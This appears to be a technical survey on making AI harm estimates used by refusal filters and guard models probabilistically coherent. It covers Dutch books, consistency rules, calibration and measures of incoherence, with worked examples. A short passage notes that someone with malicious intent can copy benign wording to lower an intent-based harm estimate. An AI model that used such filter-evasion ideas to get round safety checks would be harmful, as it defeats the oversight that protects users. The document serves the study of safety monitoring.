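# Making neural harm estimates probabilistically coherent: constraints, training and repair

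## What coherence asks of a harm estimate

A harm estimate is a model's probability that a stated harm follows if a system answers a given request or takes a given action. Operators can set a refusal threshold and have the system decline any request whose harm estimate exceeds it, before anything reaches the user. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest form of this arrangement, in which harm is a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the context and the proposed action, and the system rejects a candidate action when that probability is too high.

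The arrangement relies on having one number to compare. But a neural network produces a number for each question it is given, and its answers to several questions about the same request can contradict each other. Estimates are coherent when they contain no such contradictions. What coherence requires of a harm estimate depends partly on where the estimate comes from, because some numbers that look like harm estimates measure something else.

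### Where the number comes from

Chat services commonly screen text with a guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Most recent guard models are language models that output the label as a single word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to get a probability from such a model by rescaling the network's raw scores z for the two label words so that they sum to one.

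p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the raw score for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the score for "safe", the probability of the label "unsafe" is 0.88. This is an estimate of how likely a moderator would be to classify the text as unsafe, and that label can be correct even if nobody is harmed.

Prompts are labelled malicious far more often than they lead to harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge the responses. Of the prompts, 53% were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the models. Part of that gap arises because two of the four source datasets use "malicious" for attempts to smuggle instructions into a model, which need not involve anything dangerous. A harmful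 response is also only text, and at least one more step must follow before anyone is injured.

The guard in *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is an in-between case. It estimates from the first few words of a response how likely the finished response is to be unsafe. To make each training target, the researchers sampled 16 continuations from the same starting point and took the share that a judge model flagged. The estimate is a real forecast, because the response can still turn out either way, but it forecasts the judge model's verdict.

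We can ask a general-purpose language model directly for the probability we need, such as the chance that answering a request leads to a serious injury within a year. The model may write "10%", but it is unclear what that figure is based on. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports evidence that models' stated confidence partly mimics how people express confidence in the training text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's answers came true 70% of the time when it had stated a probability of 93%, and 44% of the time when it had stated 75%. The football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaged over seven model versions, showed no consistent bias. The quality of stated probabilities therefore varies with the model and the subject, and none of these tests covered harm estimates.

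LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit with Yoshua Bengio as co-president, has proposed a predictor called Scientist AI that would also answer the question directly. It is still a design, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way. The predictor would take a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and return the probability that it is true, whereas an ordinary language model assigns probabilities to the next word. LawZero intends the predictor to report probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. To that end, the training data separate "X is true" from "someone wrote X", so that the network learns to explain human text instead of imitating it, and no training signal depends on how the network's answers affect the world.

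LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example of a refusal. A user enters the claim that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives it a probability of 55%. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding software checks a second probability, that the release will cause an outcome the designers have listed as harmful. This probability is 30%, so the software withholds the prediction.

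*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal with a slightly different rule. The system estimates the probability of harm if it answers and if it stays silent, converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. If answering would move the probability of harm from 0.04 to 0.10, the log-odds rise by about 0.98. If the probability is 0.30 either way, the rise is zero and the system answers. A plain refusal threshold would block that second answer, even though blocking it would not lower the estimated probability of harm.

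The safety argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. The paper lists deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument does not cover. A harm estimate that accidentally contradicts related estimates is an honest mistake, so even a predictor that met every condition of the argument would need a separate check on its coherence.

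### Four answers about one request

Take a single request and a refusal threshold of 0.12. Let H be the event "answering leads to serious injury within a year". Let H1 and H2 be two exclusive routes that together make up H; for instance, H1 could cover the cases in which the user is among the injured, and H2 those in which only other people are. Let N be "not H". Someone puts the four questions to a network one at a time and gets these raw answers:

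| Event | Raw answer |
|---|---|
| H: serious injury within a year | 0.10 |
| H1: injury by the first route | 0.09 |
| H2: injury by the second route | 0.06 |
| N: no serious injury within a year | 0.85 |

Each answer is plausible on its own, but together they are inconsistent in two ways. The routes make up H and cannot both happen, so their probabilities should sum to that of H, which is 0.10, but they sum to 0.15. Either H or N must happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95.

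A set of probabilities is coherent when all of them could come from one probability distribution. The three possible outcomes here are injury by the first route, injury by the second, and no injury. The probability of H must equal the sum of the probabilities of the first two outcomes, and the probability of N must equal that of the third. The four raw answers are incoherent because no distribution over these outcomes produces all four.

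The contradictions matter because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Software that reads the network's estimate of H gets 0.10 and answers the request. For the same request and network, software that reads the estimate of N and subtracts it from 1 gets 0.15 and refuses, as does software that adds up the routes. A programmer who chose one of these methods for convenience has unknowingly decided whether the request is answered.

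Coherence rules out the raw set of answers as a whole, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Raising H to 0.15 would make the set coherent with a single change, because the answers for H1, H2 and N already sum to 1. But H 0.10, H1 0.06, H2 0.04 and N 0.90 are also coherent, and with those numbers the system would answer.

### Dutch books

An old way to make "could come from one distribution" concrete is to treat each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and to suppose that the model must buy or sell tickets at its own prices. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes the model lose money whatever happens.

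The four raw answers allow at least two ways to make a sure profit. A bettor can buy a ticket on H for 0.10 and one on N for 0.85, spending 0.95 to receive 1, because exactly one of them pays out. The bettor can also buy H for 0.10 and sell tickets on H1 and H2 to the model for 0.15 in total. If an injury happens by either route, the bettor collects 1 on H and owes 1 on the ticket for that route. If no injury happens, none of the three tickets pays. Both sets of bets earn the bettor 0.05 whatever happens.

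The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. If the prices all come from one distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so a bundle of such bets cannot make money in every outcome. For the converse, each combination of answers can be represented as a point in space, and the coherent combinations form a convex region. A flat surface can separate any point outside this region from the whole region, and the coefficients of that surface give the stakes of a Dutch book.

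The bets can be hypothetical and still be useful. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the theorem to measure how incoherent a model is, and they point out that the test requires no knowledge of what actually happened. It needs only the model's answers and the logical relations between the events. This is a considerable advantage for harm estimates. Checking the forecast in the example against reality would take a year, and serious injuries are probably rare enough that a year of data would provide little evidence of its accuracy.

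### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

An estimator can be free of Dutch books and still be wrong about the world. One that gives H the probability 0 and N the probability 1 for every request is perfectly coherent, but it never refuses anything. Estimates should therefore also be calibrated and accurate. Calibration means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time, so a tenth of all requests with a harm estimate of 0.10 should end in injury. Accuracy is how close each estimate is to what happened in that case. Its usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A harm estimate of 0.10 scores 0.01 if nobody is hurt and 0.81 if somebody is.

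An estimator can have any one of the three properties and lack the other two. Imagine 100 requests, of which 50 lead to injury, and three estimators that each answer both H and N for every request:

| What it has | Its answers | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence only | H 0.9 and N 0.1 for every request | Yes | No: events given 0.9 happen half the time | 0.41 |
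| Calibration only | H 0.5 for every request; N 0.6 for a group of 50 in which 30 end harmlessly, and 0.4 for the other 50, in which 20 do | No: the sums are 1.1 and 0.9 | Yes | 0.245 |
| Accuracy only | 0.8 for whichever of H and N comes true, 0.1 for the other | No: the sum is 0.9 | No: events given 0.8 always happen | 0.025 |

An estimator that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25, and the calibrated estimator does hardly better. The accurate estimator is neither coherent nor calibrated, but it would make every refusal decision correctly at any threshold on H between 0.1 and 0.8.

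Real guard models have similar problems. Liu and colleagues tested one called WildGuard on prompts written to slip past safety measures. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its actual rate of correct verdicts by an average of 34.9 percentage points. Newer guards do better but are still miscalibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average difference of about 14 points for Qwen3Guard and 9 for the paper's own model, over a different set of tests. A guard like WildGuard may work well as a yes-or-no filter, but a threshold of 0.12 on its score could not be read as a 12% probability.

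How coherence relates to the other two in practice is less settled. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which examined how language models interpret words for probability, found self-consistency and calibration only loosely related. Andrews and Sarkar found a much closer relationship between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models about next-day stock returns, and ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). But this result compares different models, and better models may simply be better at both. If so, making one model's answers agree with each other would not necessarily make them more accurate.

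### Why the answers do not fit by themselves

When a network answers each question in a separate pass, nothing in the computation compares the answers. A guard model rescales its outputs so that "safe" and "unsafe" sum to one within a single pass, but no such step links the answers about H and N, which the network computes in separate passes from different texts. Because the same weights produce both answers, training may make them roughly agree, but it can't be relied on to do more. The Scientist AI predictor has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues define it as a function without memory that assigns one number to each query, and they accept that in practice it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". They call its quick single-pass answers potentially incoherent, and add a slower mode that averages over sampled explanations to make the answers more coherent.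 Andrews and Sarkar asked their 14 questions about each stock's next-day return in 14 independent sessions, to mimic users who share no context, and found contradictions in all 15 models, though those in the best model were small.

Methods for removing the contradictions differ in when they act. Some are applied when the model is questioned, and average its answers over several wordings or ask related questions together. Others are applied in training, and penalise the model for scoring paraphrases differently, breaking logical rules or accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss (a Dutch book). Others are applied after the model has answered, and use a solver to revise a store of its yes-or-no beliefs or move its probabilities to the nearest coherent set.

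## Deciding which harm questions are linked, and by what rule

All of these methods need a list of questions whose answers constrain one another, and the network does not supply it. The estimates "serious injury, 0.10" and "death, 0.12" contradict each other only once someone has specified that every death counts as a serious injury. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) describe each entry on such a list as a relation between questions, such as "the second is the negation of the first", paired with a condition on their probabilities, such as "they sum to 1". The condition follows from the relation and the probability axioms, but the relation is a judgement about what sentences mean and can be wrong.

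### The rules

The rules below concern a single request, and every probability in them assumes that the system answers it. As in the earlier example, H is serious injury within a year, H1 and H2 are the two mutually exclusive routes to it, and N is no serious injury.

| Rule | Formula | Harm example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | P(A) = P(B) | "Someone suffers a serious injury within a year" and "within a year there is at least one serious injury" |
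| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | H and N |
| Entailment (A cannot happen without B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | A death is no more likely than a death or serious injury |
| Partition (exclusive parts make up A) | P(A1) + … + P(An) = P(A) | H1 and H2 add up to H |
| Conjunction | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | With 0.09 for injury to the user and 0.08 for injury to a bystander, injury to both is at most 0.08 |
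| Disjunction | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | Injury to at least one of the two is between 0.09 and 0.17 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(Z) P(A given Z) + P(not Z) P(A given not Z) | Z is malicious intent, worked out below |

The range in the disjunction example straddles the refusal threshold of 0.12 used earlier, so the rule alone does not settle whether to answer. The decision also depends on how often the two injuries happen together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run. In its example, a classifier gives two messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential material, and a threshold of 0.50 applied to each message lets both through. The probability that at least one is confidential could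 be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, or 0.59 if the two are independent. A monitor that assumes the worst case uses 0.70 and blocks the action. Engineers can get a tighter figure only by declaring how the errors are correlated.

Some rules catch very little because their limits often allow any answer. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 50 rules on 21 fairly small models that answer fixed-format questions about business texts. For statements in groups of three or more, the lower limit on the probability of the conjunction was zero or less in 84% of tests, and the upper limit on the probability of the disjunction was 1 or more in 76%, so no answer could have broken those limits in those tests. When harms are rare, the lower limit on a conjunction is almost always zero, but the upper limit on a disjunction becomes strict. For example, if two harms each have a probability of 0.01, the probability that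 at least one occurs can be no more than 0.02.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, propose ranking rules by how hard they are to satisfy by chance. A rule's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of true/false combinations that satisfy it. "A and B have the same truth value" holds in two of the four combinations, so it scores 1 bit. "A entails B" holds in three of the four, so it scores only 0.42 bits.

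Two published lists help in checking that no rule is missing. Paleka and colleagues' ten checks include every rule in the table, with partition in the two-part form P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). They also include the identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) and the product rule for chains of two or three events. The product rule is useful for harms that need several steps. If a user makes a toxin with probability 0.2, someone touches it with probability 0.1 given that, and an injury follows with probability 0.5 given both, the probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01.

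Feng's catalogue adds rules for scales, thresholds and counts. A model might divide its probability among "no injury", "minor", "serious" and "fatal", and separately estimate the probability that the injury will be serious or worse. That estimate should equal the sum of its probabilities for "serious" and "fatal". Similarly, "more than ten people injured" can't be more likely than "more than one".

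Some incoherent estimates pass every rule about pairs and are caught only by a rule that covers more outcomes at once. Suppose a model gives three outcomes a probability of 0.4 each and rules out any two happening together. Each pair sums to 0.8, which is allowed, but all three sum to 1.2, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't sum to more than 1.

### Total probability over an unstated fact

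Whether an answer leads to harm often depends on something the request leaves out, such as what the asker intends. Take a network that puts the probability of malicious intent at 0.02, the probability of harm given malice at 0.5, and the probability of harm otherwise at 0.001. Total probability then fixes the harm estimate:

P(harm) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.011

The same network outputs 0.05 when queried directly. With a refusal threshold of 0.03, software would refuse the request if it used this direct estimate but answer it if it used the estimate calculated from intent.

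Raising the probability of harm given malice cannot close the gap, because even certain harm would bring the total only to 0.021. Either the probability of malice would have to rise from 0.02 to about 0.10, or the probability of harm from everyone else would have to rise from 0.001 to about 0.04, or the direct answer is too high. A reviewer can judge which of these is most plausible.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this test on seven current models, in settings such as fault diagnosis and news reports. The models had to infer the unstated fact from records, for instance judging from a source's past reports whether the source is careful. Each question was a separate call, so a fact with two states took five calls. When the direct answer and the sum disagreed strongly, neither was reliably more accurate. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of such cases, while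 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, the direct answer had the smaller average error. So there is no general reason to prefer 0.011 to 0.05.

Potash also kept the target probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because the law holds almost trivially near 0 or 1. Most harm estimates presumably lie below that range. Figures of 0.011 and 0.05 would agree within a tolerance of 0.05, even though the second is more than four times the first.

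### When two wordings ask the same question

The same-meaning rule looks like the safest in the table. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) test it in *From Prompts to Posteriors* under the name extensionality, which requires an event to keep the same probability however someone describes it. The other rules depend on it. If one wording of H gets 0.10 and another gets 0.15, whether the probabilities of H and N sum to 1 depends on which wording the tester used.

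Wording can carry information, which makes it harder to decide which questions are linked. In a well-known experiment described in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the outcomes were given as survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, and when the same outcomes were given as deaths, 44% did. This difference is usually considered a mistake. *Constructive Decision Theory* is more cautious, because its formal framework does not require a decision maker to treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as the same statement, even if the modeller does.

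Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions are equivalent for a decision only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with minced beef. The label "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" suggests that it is usually less fatty, so a shopper who reacts differently to the two labels may be making a sensible inference.

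The wording of a request to an AI system is likewise evidence about the asker. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* contrasts a user who asks for shoplifting methods with a shop owner who asks which methods to look out for. A list of methods is a poor response to the first, but the model should answer the second, even though much of the content is the same. In the numbers above, suppose the shop owner's wording leaves the probability of malice at 0.02 and the blunt wording raises it to 0.10. The harm estimates are then 0.011 and 0.051. Both are right, and a rule that made them equal would discard evidence about intent.

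There is also a good case against letting wording change the estimate. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) accepts that it is rational to use informative wording, but also proves that ordinary training on text can make a model's answers depend on style. In a deployed system, the asker freely chooses the language or format of a question, and that choice isn't evidence of whether the stated fact is true. This argument is weaker for harm, because the asker's intent affects the outcome, but it still applies. A thief can easily type the shop owner's sentence, and OpenAI concedes in its document that tips for deterring shoplifters can end up helping them. If thieves learn that the wording matters, more of them will use it, and it will become weaker evidence of intent.

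Models also react to details that aren't evidence. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant context could make stock forecasts ten times as incoherent. So when a harm estimate changes with the phrasing of the question, some of the change is probably noise, and the fact that wording is sometimes informative doesn't excuse it.

This problem can be avoided by keeping the user's request the same word for word and rewording only the question the software asks about it. Changing "How likely is a serious injury?" to "What is the chance that someone is badly hurt?" reveals nothing about the user, so the equality rule is safe if the two questions mean the same thing. Feng's tests also keep the text fixed and vary the questions about it. *FramingQA* (2026) likewise counts a change of answer as a framing effect only when the evidence and the fact it determines stay fixed.

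When the wording of a request changes, the operator must decide whether the harm estimate should stay the same. Dragonevskiy applies the equality rule only across wordings that the operator has declared to preserve meaning. An operator might reasonably declare spelling and punctuation uninformative, but not a stated profession or purpose. This declaration is a policy choice, and it discards useful information if the ignored wording was relevant to the risk.

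### Estimates for different answers

The probability axioms also leave some estimates unconstrained by one another even though they seem related. For example, one answer might name a supplier of a chemical and another might explain how to misuse it. A model estimates the probability of harm as 0.01 if the system gives only the first answer, 0.01 if it gives only the second, and 0.40 if it gives both. These estimates are coherent because a single distribution can yield all three, such as one in which each condition has probability one third and harm follows in 1%, 1% and 40% of cases respectively. The disjunction rule would cap the last estimate at 0.02, but it doesn't apply here because it concerns two events under one condition, and these are three mutually exclusive conditions.

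Linking the harm estimate for both answers together to the estimates for each alone requires a causal assumption. Assuming that any harm that follows both answers would also have followed one of them alone, the cap of 0.02 applies and 0.40 is too high. That assumption is false for this pair, because the danger comes from combining the answers. A weaker assumption, that giving one more answer never lowers the risk, fails when the extra answer is a safety warning. Anyone who lists such a rule should mark it as an assumption about the world, so that nobody mistakes a violation for a contradiction in the model.

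The law of total probability does link the two estimates if the first assumes only that the system gives the first answer, and leaves open whether it also gives the second. A harm probability of 0.01 given the first answer and 0.40 given both are consistent only if the second answer follows the first at most 2.5% of the time. If the model also estimates that the second answer follows the first half the time, its estimates are inconsistent.

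Records of past harm raise a related problem. Suppose an earlier filter refused nine in ten malicious requests and answered everyone else. With the figures for intent used above, about 0.2% of the answered requests would lead to harm, but a system that answered everyone would see 1.1%. Averaging over intent corrects for this:

P(harm if the system answers) = sum over intents of P(intent) × P(harm given an answer and that intent)

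The formula is valid only if intent is the only thing that influences both which requests the filter let through and whether harm follows, and if answering does not change the intent. Potash tests the same formula, known as the back-door adjustment, on tables of counts designed to meet these conditions, and the models nearly always satisfy it. An operator with real logs would have to justify assuming that the conditions hold.

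### Where the rules come from

Handwritten rules, such as the logical formulas of Richardson and colleagues or the security policies of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, are the easiest to inspect, but they are slow to write for the wide variety of requests a chat service receives.

Templates produce many rules at once because the relation is built into the sentence. Putting "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" in front of any question gives its exact negation. In Feng's tests, however, the probabilities of a question and its negation summed to within 0.05 of 1 in only 7% of cases with such templates, compared with 42% with negations in natural language. In 87% of the template failures, the model gave both the question and its negation probabilities above 0.5, or both below. Such a failure may show that the model misread an awkward sentence, and is weaker evidence of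 how it judges the risk.

Language models can write more natural questions, but their logic needs checking. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the linked forecasting questions and used another call to reject faulty sets. For each check that needed combined questions, they had a model score how sensible it was to combine each pair, and kept the top 200 of 2,000 combinations. Their instructions to the checker include an entailment that looks valid but isn't: if half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, then Asia has at least 3 billion people. That follows only if the world population is large enough. The same mistake is easy to make with harm questions. "The user obtains the toxin" does not entail "someone suffers a serious injury", and even "someone goes to hospital" entails it only under some definitions of "serious".

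A model's approval of its own rules is weak evidence that they are correct. In building *JevBench*, Feng had one model propose 1,697 rewordings and negations and then judge them, which removed 529. A second model rejected 345 of the remaining 1,168, or 30%. In a later sample of 40 from the final set, a third model judged 39 valid. Potash likewise used a second pass and then a different model to check how claims had been split into parts. Links can also come from a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, as in the repair system ConCoRD. This is quick, but the classifier's mistakes also become rules.

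A wrong rule can make good estimates worse. Suppose a model gives accurate estimates of 0.30 for "the user obtains the toxin" and 0.10 for "someone suffers a serious injury". A false entailment rule says that the toxin estimate may not exceed the injury estimate. A repair that averages the two moves both to 0.20. If the system refuses requests when the injury estimate exceeds 0.12, it now refuses one it should have answered. The rule also wrongly implies that the original estimates allow a Dutch book. A bettor who trusts the rule sells the model a ticket that pays 1 if the user obtains the toxin for 0.30, and buys a similar ticket on injury for 0.10, expecting a sure profit of 0.20. If the user obtains the toxin and nobody is seriously injured, the bettor loses 0.80.

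## Measuring how incoherent an estimator is

If the rules are correct, a Dutch book proves that a set of harm estimates is incoherent. The size of its profit means little by itself, because multiplying every stake by a thousand also multiplies the profit by a thousand. Filbry and colleagues therefore use Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Limiting the total stake makes the profit comparable between models. Andrews and Sarkar limit it to 1 and score a model by the largest profit a bettor could then guarantee.

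### The largest guaranteed profit

The calculation starts with a list of possible worlds, which are the most specific outcomes that answers to the questions can distinguish. The running example has three. A table then records whether each event is true (1) or false (0) in each world.

| Event | Model's answer | Injury, first route | Injury, second route | No injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
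| H1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let M_ij be the table's entry for event i in world j, p_i the model's answer, and b_i the number of tickets on event i that the bettor buys (negative for tickets sold to the model). The bettor's profit in world j is the sum over events of b_i (M_ij − p_i). A sure profit is only as large as the profit in the worst world, so the task is:

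maximise t, subject to Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every world j, and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Splitting each b_i into a buying part and a selling part makes the goal and all the constraints linear. The problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when the table is small.

For the four answers above, the best bets are half a ticket on H and half a ticket on N. They cost 0.05 + 0.425 = 0.475 and pay 0.5 in every world, so the profit is 0.025. The other Dutch book in the example, buying H and selling H1 and H2, exploits a gap of the same size (0.05) but spreads the stake over three tickets, so it earns only 0.017.

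The same figure also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Changing them to H 0.125, H1 0.0775, H2 0.0475 and N 0.875 makes them coherent, and no answer moves by more than 0.025. This maximum can't be smaller, because H and N must rise by a total of 0.05, so at least one of them must rise by 0.025 or more.

To see why the two quantities agree, suppose the worlds had the probabilities in that coherent set. Every ticket's price would then be wrong by at most 0.025, so a bettor with a total stake of 1 could expect to gain at most 0.025. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one, so no set of bets can guarantee more than 0.025. Every other coherent set also gives a ceiling on the guaranteed profit, equal to the largest single change needed to reach that set. The minimax theorem shows that the lowest of these ceilings equals the best guaranteed profit. *Notes on measuring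 inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) showed this equivalence before it was used on language models, by showing that measures computer scientists had built from distances correspond to measures philosophers had built from Dutch books.

The true probabilities are coherent, whatever they are, so a profit of 0.025 means that at least one of the four answers is wrong by 0.025 or more.

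The profit depends on the list of questions. It is zero with H alone and 0.017 with H, H1 and H2, and adding N raises it to 0.025. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, so two models can be compared only on the same list.

The program also has to cover the whole list of answers at once, because measuring only the smallest contradictory groups can understate the incoherence. Suppose a model gives H1 0.51, H2 0.50 and H 0.80. H1 and H2 contradict each other, because the probabilities of two exclusive events can't sum to 1.01, while H is compatible with either of them alone. Measured on H1 and H2 only, the profit is 0.005. With H included it is 0.07, because H1 and H2 are the two routes to H and should sum to 0.80. De Bona and Finger used a case like this to prove that a measure can't leave out answers like H if it is to change smoothly with the probabilities and equal zero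 only for coherent sets.

### Gaps between small probabilities

The betting profit is an absolute measure, so a gap between 0.01 and 0.05 counts the same as one between 0.50 and 0.54. The Euclidean distance is also absolute. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes needed to reach the nearest coherent set. Methods that repair probabilities often use this distance because the Brier score also squares errors. In the running example, reaching the nearest coherent set means changing the four answers by 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, which gives a distance of 0.039.

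Potash uses a relative measure. For the law of total probability, the residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum calculated from the parts. In the earlier example about the asker's intent, the direct harm estimate was 0.05 and the sum was 0.011. The absolute gap is only about 0.04, but the log-odds are −2.94 and −4.50, so the residual is about 1.56. This means the odds of harm are almost five times as high under the direct answer as under the sum. The same absolute gap between 0.50 and 0.54 would be a log-odds gap of only 0.16.

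The measures rank the two examples in opposite orders. To calculate the betting profit and the distance for the intent example, we first multiply out the conditional estimates to get probabilities for "malicious and harmful" (0.010) and "harmful without malice" (0.001).

| Example | Betting profit | Euclidean distance | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H 0.10, but 0.15 from N | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.46 |
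| Harm 0.05 directly, but 0.011 from intent | 0.013 | 0.023 | 1.56 |

The first example is nearly twice as incoherent as the second by the absolute measures, but the second is more than three times as incoherent as the first in log-odds. Most harm estimates are probably small, so an absolute measure alone will understate the contradictions among them.

Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so Potash raised every answer below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered every answer above 0.99 to 0.99. That did not affect the study's conclusions, because its questions had answers in the middle of the range. For rare harms, it would hide large disagreements. Estimates of 0.0001 and 0.009 differ ninetyfold, but both would become 0.01 and count as perfect agreement. Rounding also hides differences between small probabilities. A model that answers in whole percentages gives 0.01 for anything from 0.005 to 0.015, a range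 of 1.1 in log-odds. A test on harm estimates therefore needs a floor much lower than 0.01 and answers with more decimal places.

The betting figure also depends on how stakes are limited, so it is hard to interpret unless the limit is stated. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's current prediction equals the average prediction it expects to make after learning more. If a network will output 0.5 on learning that the asker is malicious and 0.001 otherwise, its current estimate should be 0.011. They limit the bets by the wealth available to cover losses, and find that the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of that wealth. For a yes-or-no event, D is the absolute gap between the current prediction and the expected average. With a current estimate of 0.05, the loss would be 3.8% of wealth, compared with 0.013 per unit of stake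 in the table.

### Stock forecasts by 15 models

Paleka and colleagues checked selected relations, whereas Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program to test everything that coherence implies for a list of events. They chose stock returns because the logical relations between events are exact. For each of 100 stock-days in late 2025, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and had it estimate the probability of events on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine to form 14 events, excluding the certain and impossible events.

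In one response, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the range combining them, instead of the sum, 0.7833. With these probabilities as prices, buying a third of a ticket on each part and selling a third of a ticket on the whole earns 0.011 whatever the outcome.

Average profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 answers has to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it doesn't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. The profit for that model varied across the 100 stock-days, reaching at least 0.001 on 48 of them and at least 0.01 on six.

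The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding 16 events about two stocks together, such as "A falls sharply and B rises", raised the profit by 0.0024, more than the original figure. Since adding questions can only raise the profit, the researchers ran a second comparison with eight questions in every set. Some sets included all the joint events that make up one simpler event, and others spread the joint events around so that they imposed fewer constraints. The first kind of set had higher profits, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. This matters for harm estimates because the useful rules, such as splitting harm by route or by intent, link events in the same way.

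Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person asking, and most made the forecasts significantly less coherent. An uninformed guess ("my gut says the probability is around 70%") and an expression of optimism about the stock reduced coherence the most, but mentions of a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee also reduced it. Relevant information didn't reliably help. Giving the past frequency of each range lowered the profit, while adding the company's name and a news headline raised it. Real requests are full of moods, numbers and personal details, so an estimator that looks coherent on bare test questions may be much less coherent in use.

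They also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. Profits on those questions were 0.007 to 0.008, three to four times the next-day figure. Averaging repeated answers and putting related questions in one prompt also changed the result.

### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

Potash's test of the law of total probability shows whether a contradiction reflects the model's judgement or an accident of phrasing, which a single test can't do. One item asks whether a textile plant will close, and the unstated fact is whether a newspaper that reported on it is careful. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. Together these give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is the correct answer when the question is asked directly. The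 residual measures how far a model's own answers, each from a separate call, are from satisfying this equation.

Potash asked some of the items three times, changing only how the question opened, for instance from "How likely is it that" to "Estimate the probability that". If r is the residual for one item in one wording, the split is:

noise² = average over items of the variance of r across the three wordings

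persistence² = average over items of (mean of r over the three wordings)² − noise²/3

The subtraction is needed because averaging three wordings reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose one item has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2. Each has a variance of 0.04, so the noise is 0.2. The means are 0.3 and 0, and the average of their squares is 0.045. Subtracting 0.013, a third of the variance, leaves 0.032, so the persistence is about 0.18. The first item is incoherent in every wording, while the second is only unstable. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the persistence counts as zero.

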